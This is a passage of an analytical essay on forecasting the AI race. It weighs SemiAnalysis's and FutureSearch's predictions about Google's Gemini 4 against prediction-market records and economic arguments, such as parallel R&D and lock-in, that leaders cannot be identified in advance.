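Kan and colleagues first pointed to Google's weak models and the departure of staff, including most of Gemini's best specialists in reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error behind recent progress. Google had also agreed to sell Anthropic more than a fifth of the TPUs it would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to those it rented out. According to the article, Meta and xAI could reclaim the capacity they were selling, but Google could not. Kan and colleagues took this as proof that Google's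 managers preferred cloud profits to leading in AI, and they thought the company lacked the "conviction" to build AI that improves itself. They considered whether a new team might start afresh and do better, but dismissed the idea because they saw the real problem as a slow and timid culture that would outlast any reshuffle.

Turing Post, an AI newsletter, read the same events differently. It described Google as behind and divided, but also as spending heavily to catch up and moving DeepMind's researchers onto agents, AI that carries out long tasks by itself. Nolan's sources partly agree, saying that coding had become a "big focus" and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was deeply involved. One engineer said that Google usually responded to a failing project by reorganizing it and moving compute around. If so, a reshuffle is both evidence of trouble and the start of an attempt to fix it.

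### Google comes back

Gemini 4 Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra on September 30. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points on October 28, 82 days after SemiAnalysis put the chance of that at zero. Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, overtook it on November 9.

Carbon's first place contradicts the August article's forecast, because Kan and colleagues had themselves used Artificial Analysis scores to show that Gemini was in eighth or ninth place. The result was not due to a more lenient index. Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version the day before, and Argon scored worse on it, going from level with GPT-6 Astra to seven points behind. There are still fair reasons not to call Google the clear leader. Carbon was a restricted release, led by a single point and held first place for twelve days. It came first on four of the nine tests in the index, but Artificial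 Analysis found it second to Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, 59 to 62 on a separate index, and behind several models in office-type knowledge work.

The worst mistake was judging Google's next model by its current ones. In August, Google's best recent release was a Flash model, so the ranking compared a cheaper product with its rivals' flagships. An outsider could have known that Google's new flagships tend to arrive near the top, since FutureSearch's own August analysis noted that both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone straight to first place. Coding, the weakness everyone agreed on, also turned out to be fixable within months. On one test of work in a computer terminal, Artificial Analysis measured 57% for Argon, 53 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

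The argument about compute was hasty. Anthropic's share, a fifth of Google's chips, is large, but Gemini depends on how many chips are left, and the August article did not give that number. Alphabet had said in July that it was starting its most ambitious training run yet, so Google evidently had enough compute for a leading model in 2026. However, its contracts with Anthropic run for years, and Anthropic's share could still hurt Gemini in 2027 if chips stay scarce.

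"Conviction" is harder to test. Kan and colleagues measured it mainly by whether a company keeps its compute, and by that measure Google had little conviction but recovered anyway. If they now said that Google must have found its conviction over the summer, they could explain any outcome the same way, and conviction would be no use for predicting outcomes.

Meta's record is mixed. It passed Google almost at once. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave Meta's new model 51 points on July 10, the day after SemiAnalysis's article. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50, and Google was not among them. But SemiAnalysis had tested Muse Spark 1.1 before its release, so this part of its prediction needed little foresight. By autumn, Google was ahead again. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives Meta's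 September model 37 points, far below either Gemini 4 model, on a later and harder version of the index than the one used in July. Meta's next model, Muse Wonder, was already out when Carbon took first place.

Muse Wonder's score on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, supports SemiAnalysis's reasoning about Meta. It beat Carbon by 1659 to 1609 on the kind of task that recordings of office work should help most. The result is consistent with Meta's data program working, but it is only one test, and several other labs beat Carbon on it without Meta's recordings. Meta would need a large jump to be ahead of Google overall by early January, when the six months end.

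### Staff moves as evidence

Gemini 4 provides little evidence about whether the August departures did harm. The people who left on August 5 had been at Google while it was preparing the model, and the new leadership had been in charge for only eight weeks when Argon appeared, so neither the loss of Dean nor the promotion of Kavukcuoglu can explain much of the result. If losing senior researchers damages a lab, the effect should appear in the models that their successors design, perhaps a year later.

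It is also unclear whether departures cause poor results or follow from them. Employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because rivals offered more money, they were frustrated at being behind, and shares in a company about to go public might make them rich. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over a contract with the Pentagon. Frustration at being behind comes from poor results, so an observer who counts both the poor results and the departures partly counts the same thing twice. The other motives have little to do with how good the next model will be.

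Mike Frantzen compared 157 releases of frontier models with 171 staff moves, in an analysis that FutureSearch describes. Labs that lost more senior people went on to build better models than similar labs that lost fewer, probably because everyone recruits from the winners. Frantzen concluded that a lab's lasting strength lies in its training software and in hundreds of less famous employees. A count of famous departures is therefore a poor reason to bet against a lab, though the finding doesn't mean that departures help. For example, FutureSearch's author called OpenAI's loss of talent "the most underappreciated risk" in January, but OpenAI then spent more days of 2026 at the top of Epoch AI's index than any other lab.

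By August the same author thought that people were overestimating the harm from departures at Google. FutureSearch's forecasting system gave Gemini 4 a 90% chance of general release by the end of 2027 and, if released, a 72% chance of reaching the top five on the Artificial Analysis index. The chance of both is about 65%, which the system adjusted to 64%, but the blog post printed 72%. The system had considered the same departures that SemiAnalysis cited. FutureSearch and SemiAnalysis agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about how much they mattered.

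FutureSearch was right about the top five and badly wrong about the timing. It had expected Gemini 3.5 Pro around July 1, but Google scrapped the model. After that overly optimistic forecast, FutureSearch treated delay as normal for Google and predicted general release of Gemini 4 in June 2027, with an 80% range that began in March. Google released Argon to everyone on October 13, 2026. Industry watchers, who mostly expected November or December, came much closer. On October 16, three days after Argon's release, FutureSearch forecast that a Gemini model would most likely top the index around November 2027. It gave less than a 10% chance of that happening before late February, but a Gemini model topped the index twelve days after the forecast.

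### One forecast, and a probability of zero

Anthropic's lead should raise anyone's opinion of FutureSearch's method only modestly. Suppose a good method picks the winner 60% of the time, which is a generous assumption, and a guess among three serious contenders is right 33% of the time. A correct pick is then 1.8 times as likely from the good method as from guessing. An observer who began at 50% that the method was good should move to 64% after a correct pick and to about 38% after a wrong one. The observer also can't tell from a correct pick which of the five factors deserves the credit, since Anthropic ranked first on three of them.

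SemiAnalysis's miss is more informative because it forecast a probability of zero. If Kan and colleagues had said 30%, Carbon's success would have counted only slightly against them, but a single counterexample refutes a forecast of zero. Carbon's success refutes only that number and doesn't settle whether Google's sales of compute or its loss of researchers will matter later.

A forecast of zero would have been a mistake even if Google had never led again. The Brier score barely separates 0% from 2%. If the event doesn't happen, the two forecasts score 0 and 0.0004. If it does, they score 1 and 0.96, which are both terrible. A bet shows the difference better. Anyone who believed the chance was zero should have been willing to sell, for one cent, a promise to pay a million dollars if a Gemini model ever led again. It is hard to imagine SemiAnalysis doing so, and elsewhere in the article it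 wrote "basically zero", which probably means a percent or two.

There is a practical cost as well, because a forecaster at zero can't learn. The rule for updating on evidence is

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose that Argon's tie with GPT-6 Astra was 20 times as likely if Google was returning to the top as if it was not. A forecaster who in August had put the chance of Google's return at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, would have moved to 20 to 49, or 29%, a month before Carbon appeared. A forecaster who had put it at exactly zero would have stayed at zero, because multiplying zero odds by 20 still gives zero.

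## The view that prediction markets judge best

People who favor prediction markets, where people buy and sell bets on future events, think that a price anyone can bet against should be a better guide to the AI race than a single analyst's judgement. When SemiAnalysis put Google's chances at zero, it risked only its reputation. Betting on that opinion in a prediction market would have put money at risk too.

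The two largest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, both run monthly contracts on who has the best AI model. Trading in Polymarket's contracts totaled about $200 million between August 2025 and October 2026, based on the monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026).

### How a price becomes a forecast

A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on "Google leads at the end of October" costs 60 cents, the price implies a probability of about 60%. Someone with good reason to believe the probability is 75% expects to gain 15 cents per contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who has heard that Google's next model is late sells, which pushes the price down. The price reflects what both traders know, even though neither has to explain their reasoning or know what the other knows.

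Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices in general combine knowledge scattered among many people better than a central planner could. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch recounts this history in the magazine Asterisk (2026). He calls himself an optimist about prediction markets, though FutureSearch competes with them.

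In theory, a market has several advantages over an analyst. An engineer who would never publish a forecast can still trade on what they know. Overconfident traders lose money and therefore influence over the price. A price is also a number with a date attached, unlike SemiAnalysis's "very possible".

A price isn't exactly a probability, because traders also consider what else they could do with their money. PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that pushing a price from 97% to 99.9% means tying up a lot of money to win very little. The problem is worse for distant events. A trader who thinks an event has a 50% chance and can buy at 48 cents expects to gain about 4%, perhaps after nine months, and could lose the whole stake. Many people won't make that trade, so the price of a distant event can stay off by several percentage points.

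### What the contracts count as the best model

Both markets settle their monthly contracts by the Arena leaderboard. Arena shows a user two answers to the same request without naming the models, and the user picks the better one. It had collected over 5.3 million of these votes by spring 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026), and it turns them into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale for such ratings,

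chance that users prefer model A to model B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

where A and B are the two ratings. In early March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was four points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By this formula, users would have preferred the Claude model 50.6% of the time. Yet the contract is winner-takes-all, so a lead that small is enough to decide who has "the best AI model".

Users tend to vote for longer answers with more formatting, even when the reasoning is no better. Arena has a setting called style control that corrects for this, but both markets' main contracts use the ranking with the correction switched off. Polymarket has also offered a version with style control on, for December 2025, as shown in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*

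Kalshi's and Polymarket's rules differ in ways that can change who gets paid. Kalshi's contract is on a particular model and, under its official terms, *TOPMODEL*, settles by the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time on the chosen day. Kalshi uses a rank that allows for each model's margin of error, and breaks ties by rating, then number of votes, then release date. Polymarket's contract is on the company and settles by the leaderboard at noon. Its final tiebreaker is alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI.

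Betting on a named model is much riskier than betting on its maker. In July, September and October 2026, every model Kalshi had listed lost to one it hadn't. A trader who correctly expected Anthropic to win in September could still have lost the whole bet by choosing the wrong Claude model. Adding up the prices of the listed Claude models also doesn't give Anthropic's chances, because a new one may appear.

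### The record

Kalshi opened a contract on the best AI at the end of 2025 in November 2024. Traders broadly agreed at first that OpenAI would win, according to Kubinec in *Prediction markets*, an issue of the newsletter The Deep View. In March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, xAI rose to 35% and was the favorite for two weeks. Google then climbed slowly through the year, passed 91% when Gemini 3 came out in November, and won.

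Kubinec points out that traders favored Google well before Gemini 3. But Google was already winning the monthly contracts by August, so traders needed only to expect the leader to stay in front. In mid-August, soon after the release of GPT-5, Polymarket traders briefly expected otherwise and gave OpenAI a 73% chance of leading two weeks later, but Google won.

In late December 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5 and took first place on Arena the next day. It won every month from February to September, including March and June, and Google won October. For November, traders gave Google a 97% chance with six days left.

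The two December forecasts score badly:

March: (0.74 − 0)² = 0.55  
June: (0.65 − 0)² = 0.42

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Someone who split their belief evenly between Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have given Google a 25% chance and scored 0.06. The naive baseline was to be certain that Google, which led in December, would still lead in March and June. It scored 1 both times, even worse than the market.

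Over the whole period, the naive baseline works well only at short range. The company that won one month also won the next month in 12 of 14 cases, three months later in 8 of 12, and six months later in only 2 of 9. These cases overlap, and the lead changed only twice in 15 months, so the six-month figure mostly reflects one loss of the lead by Google and one by Anthropic.

The table compares published prices with a simple version of the baseline, which gives the latest monthly winner a 100% chance of winning again. Two of the prices come from Orrery's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June* and CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026), pages that copy Polymarket's data. The October price comes from a Taiwanese news report by 吳 (2026), *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*.

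| Time left | Date of price | Contract | Favorite | Winner | Market's score | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 6 months | Late December 2025 | June | Google, 65% | Anthropic | 0.42 | 1 |
| 3 months | Late December 2025 | March | Google, 74% | Anthropic | 0.55 | 1 |
| 3 months | March 24 | June | Anthropic, 57% | Anthropic | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 months | Late April | June | Anthropic, 49% | Anthropic | 0.26 | 0 |
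| 1 month | Start of March | March | Anthropic, 54% | Anthropic | 0.21 | 0 |
| 18 days | October 13 | October | Google, 70% | Google | 0.09 | 1 |
| 15 days | June 15 | June | Anthropic, 90% | Anthropic | 0.01 | 0 |
| 7 days | March 24 | March | Anthropic, 97% | Anthropic | 0.00 | 0 |

The market averages 0.22 and the baseline 0.38. However, the five prices from a month or more ahead average 0.33, which is worse than a coin toss. The eight prices are just those that somebody happened to publish, and four are for the same contract, so they aren't enough to determine how good the market is. Adding the August 2025 miss would raise the market's average to 0.25.

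The market did best in October. Traders had switched to Google before it had won a monthly contract, while the baseline still pointed to Anthropic. Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon two weeks earlier had given them a strong public clue. But FutureSearch had the same clue, and three days later it still thought Gemini was unlikely to lead the Artificial Analysis index soon.

### How certainty fades with distance

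On March 24, 2026, PredictMarketCap recorded Anthropic's price at 97% for the end of March, 57% for June and 48% for December. The March and June contracts have since resolved, but the December one has not.

Traders' certainty seems to fall steeply at first, but the slower decline that follows may not be real. The June prices for the four main companies add up to 116%, but probabilities can't total more than 100% when only one company can win. The prices may come from trades at different times, or there may be too few traders to correct the mismatch. Dividing each price by the total lowers Anthropic's June figure to 49%. The December prices add up to 103%, and the same correction gives Anthropic 47%. The comparison is rough because the June figure is from Polymarket and the December one is from Kalshi. Still, traders appear to have been about as unsure of the outcome three months ahead as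 nine months ahead.

This makes sense if a lead on Arena is worth little once every lab has released another model, because traders then have to rely on their opinion of the companies. In March, traders thought OpenAI had an 89% chance of releasing GPT-5.5 by the end of June, which it did.

Schwarz's article contains a much larger study. Schwarz collected markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026, removed sports, cryptocurrency and other categories that seemed useless for decisions, and kept 6,797, of which 5,703 had settled. Schwarz measured how accurate their prices were 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, trading volume and accuracy had no statistically significant relationship. The study covers politics, economics and war as well as AI, and its main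 results concern the effect of trading volume rather than how fast accuracy declines as settlement gets further away.

### Thin trading

If volume improves long-range forecasts, low volume is a problem for the long-range AI contracts, because traders put almost all their money on the current month. By June 15, they had traded $15.0 million on which company would lead at the end of June. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* opened on June 4, and an early snapshot shows $14,778 in trading, about a thousandth as much. Traders in that market gave Anthropic a 66% chance, Google 13% and OpenAI 11%.

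So little trading gives experts little reason to take part. Someone who spent two weeks working out which lab will have the most computing power in December could win at most a few thousand dollars. Kubinec also doubts that ordinary traders know much about AI companies. In late December, Polymarket prices implied a 36% chance that Anthropic would be bought by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance for OpenAI, even though both were so expensive that hardly anyone could have bought them.

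Defenders of prediction markets can reply that a poor price may still be better than a confident analyst's forecast. Around July 30, a week before SemiAnalysis's forecast of zero, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed Google at 12 cents to lead at the end of the year, with no recent trades visible in the xAI contract. Twelve percent looks low now that Google has won October, but new evidence could raise it, whereas no evidence can raise a forecast of zero. The evidence from Argon that would have moved a forecaster from 2% to 29% would have moved a forecaster at 12% to 73%.

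### Votes instead of capability

OpenAI won no monthly contracts between August 2025 and October 2026, yet it led Epoch AI's index for more of 2026 than any other lab. On November 24, traders were almost certain that Google would win the month, while Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index. Traders were not necessarily wrong in either case, because they were forecasting Arena votes, but even an accurate price will mislead a reader who takes "best AI model" literally.

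Schwarz considers this a serious flaw because AI experts, he writes, don't regard Arena as a credible measure, since it counts votes instead of scoring tasks. Schwarz concludes that the AI contracts are too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. This conclusion seems too harsh for a company that sells a chatbot, since the product's value depends partly on what users prefer. It is fair for most other purposes, especially when Arena's style control is off.

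The problem is with the question, though, and an exchange can ask a better one. Kalshi has a contract on which company will lead in coding at the end of 2026, settled by LiveBench, a benchmark of programming tasks whose questions change regularly so that models can't memorize the answers. A contract on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be closer still to what most people mean by capability, but the index's scores change as new results come in, so the rules would have to set a date for the final reading.

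### Insider trading

Employees of AI companies know things that would be valuable to a trader. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, The Information reported. OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, Wired reported, according to Gizmodo.

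The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, many of them bets on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* explains that the firm looked at signs such as account age and bet size. These signs are grounds for suspicion but can't prove that a trader had inside information.

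In the largest case, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with using internal data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket, after risking about $2.75 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). These are allegations, and the bets that Fortune (2026) describes were on which people would top Google's search rankings. But Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* reports that the same account had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Gemini 3 would launch.

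Insider trading breaks both exchanges' rules and federal law, and GBH (2026) reports that experts doubt the exchanges can catch much of it. Some supporters of prediction markets see insider trading as an advantage because insiders push the price towards the truth. That argument is reasonable for someone who only reads the price. If an engineer at OpenAI knows that a model will come out on Thursday, the market gives a better forecast when that engineer trades in it.

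Insider trading mostly improves prices for the near future, which are already fairly good. Insiders may know their own lab's release date and latest test scores, but they seldom know the same about every rival, and nobody inside any lab knows who will lead in nine months. Other traders who expect to lose to insiders may also stop trading, which would leave fewer people to correct mistakes about the more distant future.

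### Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are another way to combine many opinions. They ask participants for probabilities and rank them by accuracy, usually with no money at stake. Metaculus, Schwarz's former employer, has collected thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years on subjects including technology. Schwarz tried to compare such sites with the real-money markets but found too few questions in common, and concluded that nobody has shown the markets to be more accurate.

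In August 2026, a prediction market and an expert panel gave forecasts on the same question about rival AI developers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then led the LiveBench coding ranking with 85.99 points, two more than OpenAI's best model. Kalshi traders gave Anthropic an almost 60% chance of leading at the end of the year. The panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), which doesn't identify the panelists.

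Seven of the panel's eight members thought a possible new OpenAI coding model under its Codex brand was most likely to change the ranking. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company not listed on Kalshi would win, in which case every contract there would pay nothing. Traders stayed closer to the current ranking, while the panel gave more weight to possible releases in the next four months.

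The contract settles on December 31. If Anthropic wins, the traders' forecast for it will score 0.16 and the panel's will score 0.42. If anyone else wins, the traders' forecast will score 0.36 and the panel's will score 0.12.

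## The view that winners cannot be identified in advance

Skeptics doubt that an analyst, a market or a panel can predict who will lead in AI a year from now. They think the necessary information doesn't exist yet, because the labs produce it by competing. The arguments for this view come mostly from economics, and the best data come from American weapons programs of the 1940s and 1950s, in which officials had to choose between aircraft that nobody had flown. Skeptics usually advise investors and governments to back several approaches and drop the weaker ones as results come in, which is called a parallel-path strategy.

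### Risk and uncertainty

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, by the economist Frank Knight (1921), distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Under risk, someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. A fire insurer can't tell which house will burn down, but knows roughly how many in ten thousand will. Under uncertainty, the case is too unusual for anyone to form such a group. The AI race seems to be a case of uncertainty. There has been only one race with these companies and methods, so there are no past races from which to work out how often the lab with the best researchers wins.

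If Knight is right, a 70% chance for OpenAI is an opinion expressed as a probability. But he also thought that this makes no practical difference for a single decision, and an investor choosing a lab today will act on an opinion either way. Knight added that even true uncertainties become a little more regular in groups, such as all the judgements of one person, whose skill stays fairly stable. An average Brier score relies on the same idea. His distinction therefore gives us little reason to stop forecasting, though it does justify distrusting a probability from someone with no track record.

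### Competition as a way of finding out

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument about prices supports prediction markets, but his later work also supports the skeptics. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he said it would be absurd to hold a sports event or an examination if everyone knew the winner beforehand. He argued that competition is useful only because its results are unpredictable, and that it brings out facts people would otherwise not have known, or at least not used. On this account, an AI race is how people learn which methods work and what customers will pay for.

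Hayek thought economists could make only "pattern predictions" about the general kind of order competition produces, such as that labs will quickly copy any method that works. His theory can't be used to predict a particular event, such as Anthropic leading on December 31.

Hayek shows that nobody can know everything in advance, but he leaves open how much an observer can know, so his argument is weaker than skeptics need. People hold horse races because they don't know who will win, yet favorites still win more often than outsiders. Hayek also accepts that nobody can verify his theory in the cases that matter, because that would require knowing all the facts that competition might have discovered.

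### How bad early estimates are

Economists at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, tried to measure how much people could know in advance. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962) compared early and late production cost estimates for 22 aircraft and missiles. The latest estimate was on average 6.5 times the earliest. After adjustments for inflation and for smaller orders than planned, it was 2.4 to 3.2 times the earliest, depending on the method.

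The first estimates were too low by widely varying factors, so officials could not rely on them even to rank the designs by cost. By one of the two adjustments, the six missiles cost between 1.1 and 14.7 times their first estimates, so a missile that looked half as expensive as its rival could easily have turned out to cost more. By the same adjustment, none of the four cargo and tanker planes, which used mostly familiar technology, cost more than about 1.5 times its first estimate. This suggests that forecasts about a larger version of an existing language model deserve more trust than forecasts about a new approach, such as learning how the world works from video.

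Technical plans didn't last either. In *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), Burton Klein followed six fighter planes. Four ended up with different engines from those planned, and three with different electronics. Only one had both the components and the military role its designers had intended, and another fighter had already made it less important.

These records may exaggerate how unpredictable technology is. Marshall and Meckling note that the government usually paid contractors' costs whatever they came to, so contractors had good reason to give low estimates. In a comment printed with Klein's paper, Frederic Scherer, a Harvard economist who studied similar programs, guessed that less than 30% of the delays and extra costs came from technical problems that were both unforeseeable and unavoidable. He blamed the rest on human decisions, such as overselling a project or changing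 its requirements. Klein replied that in the reports he had read, experts mostly told officials to wait for more development. Scherer's guess may also be too low, because hindsight bias could have made the problems look more foreseeable than they were.

### Funding several approaches at once

Klein's colleague Richard Nelson turned these findings into a model in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) and a 1961 article. He concluded that parallel paths make most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system.

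Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, restates Nelson's main example. An air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is a poor design, which will also work in the end but needs $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is

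10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million

With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the expected cost is

20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million later, because the air force is more likely to have a good design to finish. It also saves about seven months. The table extends the calculation and adds Nelson's assumption that each month of waiting costs $1 million.

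| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 | $140.4 million |

Three prototypes are best if delay matters this much, and two if it doesn't matter at all. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the cheaper plan of building one prototype, testing it, and starting another only if the first is poor. Trying up to three designs this way costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. It beats all the parallel plans in the table if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. A lab that could lose its customers to a rival within a few months would probably find delay expensive and prefer parallel work.

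Scherer later calculated that when each project has a 1% chance of success, spreading the projects over two rounds is much more profitable than running them all at once, because a success in the first round makes the second unnecessary. Third and fourth rounds added little further profit.

A simpler calculation shows why an observer can be confident that an approach will succeed without knowing which one. Suppose five approaches each have a 30% chance of success, and that one approach's failure doesn't affect the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

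1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

Anyone who backs a single approach will still be wrong 70% of the time.

The cost of each approach limits how many are worth funding. The first adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success, the second 21, the third 15, the fourth 10 and the fifth 7. If success is worth $1 billion and each approach costs $100 million, the fourth just pays for itself and the fifth doesn't. If each costs $250 million, only the first is worth funding. This assumes that one success is enough. Scherer also considers markets where several successes can be valuable, and cites research in which the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of total profits. An investor in such a market has reason to back more approaches, because missing the most profitable ones would mean missing much of the profit.

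Approaches that tend to fail together are a poor hedge. Suppose all five depend on the same assumption, such as the availability of a certain kind of training data, and that it has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 60% chance. If it is false, they all fail. Each approach still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) = 0.49

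Adding more approaches of the same kind cannot raise this above 50%. Five labs that all train language models on similar data and chips therefore protect an investor much less than five labs with unrelated approaches would.

### When early luck decides

In the cases discussed so far, the best approach wins once the tests are finished. The economist Brian Arthur described a market where it may not in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His model applies to technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful as more people adopt them. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives railway track as an example, since a track width is more valuable to a railway if connecting lines use it too.

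In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Each person takes whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it:

value = personal value + r × number of earlier adopters

Here r is the number of points each earlier adopter adds to a technology's value for the next person. Suppose half of the people naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each gets 10 points from their favorite and 7.5 from the other, and r is 1. At first everyone chooses their favorite. Once A is three adopters ahead, a person who prefers B gets half a point more from A, because A's lead is worth 3 points and their preference only 2.5. From then on everyone chooses A, and the market is locked in.

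An observer who knows all these numbers can be sure that one technology will take over but has only a 50% chance of naming it. A's chance rises to 67% after one person has chosen it, and to 83% once it leads by two. Lock-in takes nine adopters on average. A forecast is therefore no better than a guess at the start but quickly becomes easy. Without increasing returns (r = 0), the observer could predict from the start that the market would split about equally.

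The worse technology can win. Suppose each new adopter adds two points to B's value but only one to A's, and the first three people all happen to prefer A, which has a one in eight chance. The fourth person and everyone after them then choose A, whichever they prefer. With ten adopters, A gives 20 points to people who prefer it and 17.5 to the rest. B with ten adopters would have given them 27.5 and 30, respectively.

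In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur defines a "small event" as one that the observer doesn't know about. The order of arrival is random only to someone who doesn't know who is coming next. An outsider who learned which large customers were about to sign contracts could beat the 50% forecast.

The model also assumes that nobody owns the technologies or can change their price. But AI companies own their models, and a company with a better model can cut its price to win customers from the leader. Many customers can switch between language models without replacing much of their software. The lead also changed repeatedly in 2026, which makes it hard to believe that the market has locked in to one company. Lock-in to a technical approach is more plausible, because chips, software and training build up around it.

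### Ideas that suit the available chips

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that arrives before suitable machines exist can look like a failure, which delays progress. Hooker expects the problem to grow as chips become more specialized, because unusual ideas will run slowly on them and cost more to try.

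*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current AI. Deep learning took off when researchers found that graphics chips suited it. Chip designers now optimize for Transformers, and the paper warns that this could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which produces a passage by repeatedly refining all of it instead of writing one token after another. If text diffusion lost to Transformers on today's chips, the result wouldn't show which would be better with chips designed for each. Sutton's history of methods that won by using more computation has the same weakness, because the methods that lost may have needed a different kind of machine.

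Researchers have some influence over the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build them.

The hardware lottery is a reason to doubt that the best idea will win, but a weaker reason to doubt that observers can predict which idea will win. Chips take years to design and manufacture, so their features are often public well before the models that run on them. Someone who knows what next year's chips do well has a useful clue about which methods will do well on them.

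### Objections

Skeptics who recommend a parallel-path strategy accept that people can make some judgements early. Klein compared development to solving a crime, where the task is to eliminate suspects quickly. Testing a preliminary jet engine cost perhaps $5–15 million and greatly improved predictions of the engine's performance, though serious problems could still appear after $150 million had been spent. Once a company had spent a third to a half of the full development cost, it was usually fairly clear which engines would be good. In his comment, Scherer agreed that people soon learn whether a design works at all, but thought they learn much later whether it will be reliable, cheap to run and useful. Early tests are therefore better for ruling out a hopeless approach than for choosing between two that work.

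Anyone building a portfolio also has to choose which approaches to include. The 83% figure depends on finding five approaches with a 30% chance each. Five approaches with a 5% chance each would give only a 23% chance of at least one success. The skeptic has to evaluate approaches in advance to tell the two groups apart, although this is easier than ranking the five best.

The most practical objection is cost. A frontier training system probably costs tens of billions of dollars, and no lab can build five to see which approach works. Klein accepted that parallel work loses its advantage if people can learn only by paying for the whole project. But an AI lab can test many ideas at small scale and pay for one large run, as long as the small tests are a good guide to the large one. Labs already use more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

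Parallel projects are limited by people as well as money. Scherer warned that they spread the best engineers too thinly and can give managers more options than they have time to evaluate. Rival companies avoid some of this problem because each has its own managers, and an investor can hold shares in several neolabs without running any of them. But the companies still compete for the same few researchers.

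### What would count against the view

The more plausible version of this view is that outsiders can narrow the field but can't rank the labs that remain. An observer in mid-2025 could have named a handful of companies and been right that the leaders of 2026 would be among them, which contradicts the stronger claim that no outsider can do better than chance. The weaker claim is close to the careful version of the compute view. The main difference is that a skeptic also expects an occasional winner from outside the list, with an approach that most experts had rated poorly.

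If this version is right, experts should score no better over many year-ahead forecasts than someone who lists the serious contenders and gives each an equal chance. The prediction markets of December 2025 fit this, because their two forecasts for Google scored much worse than an equal split among four companies. But Anthropic's rise in February caused both misses, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. FutureSearch's choice of Anthropic is one piece of evidence against this version.

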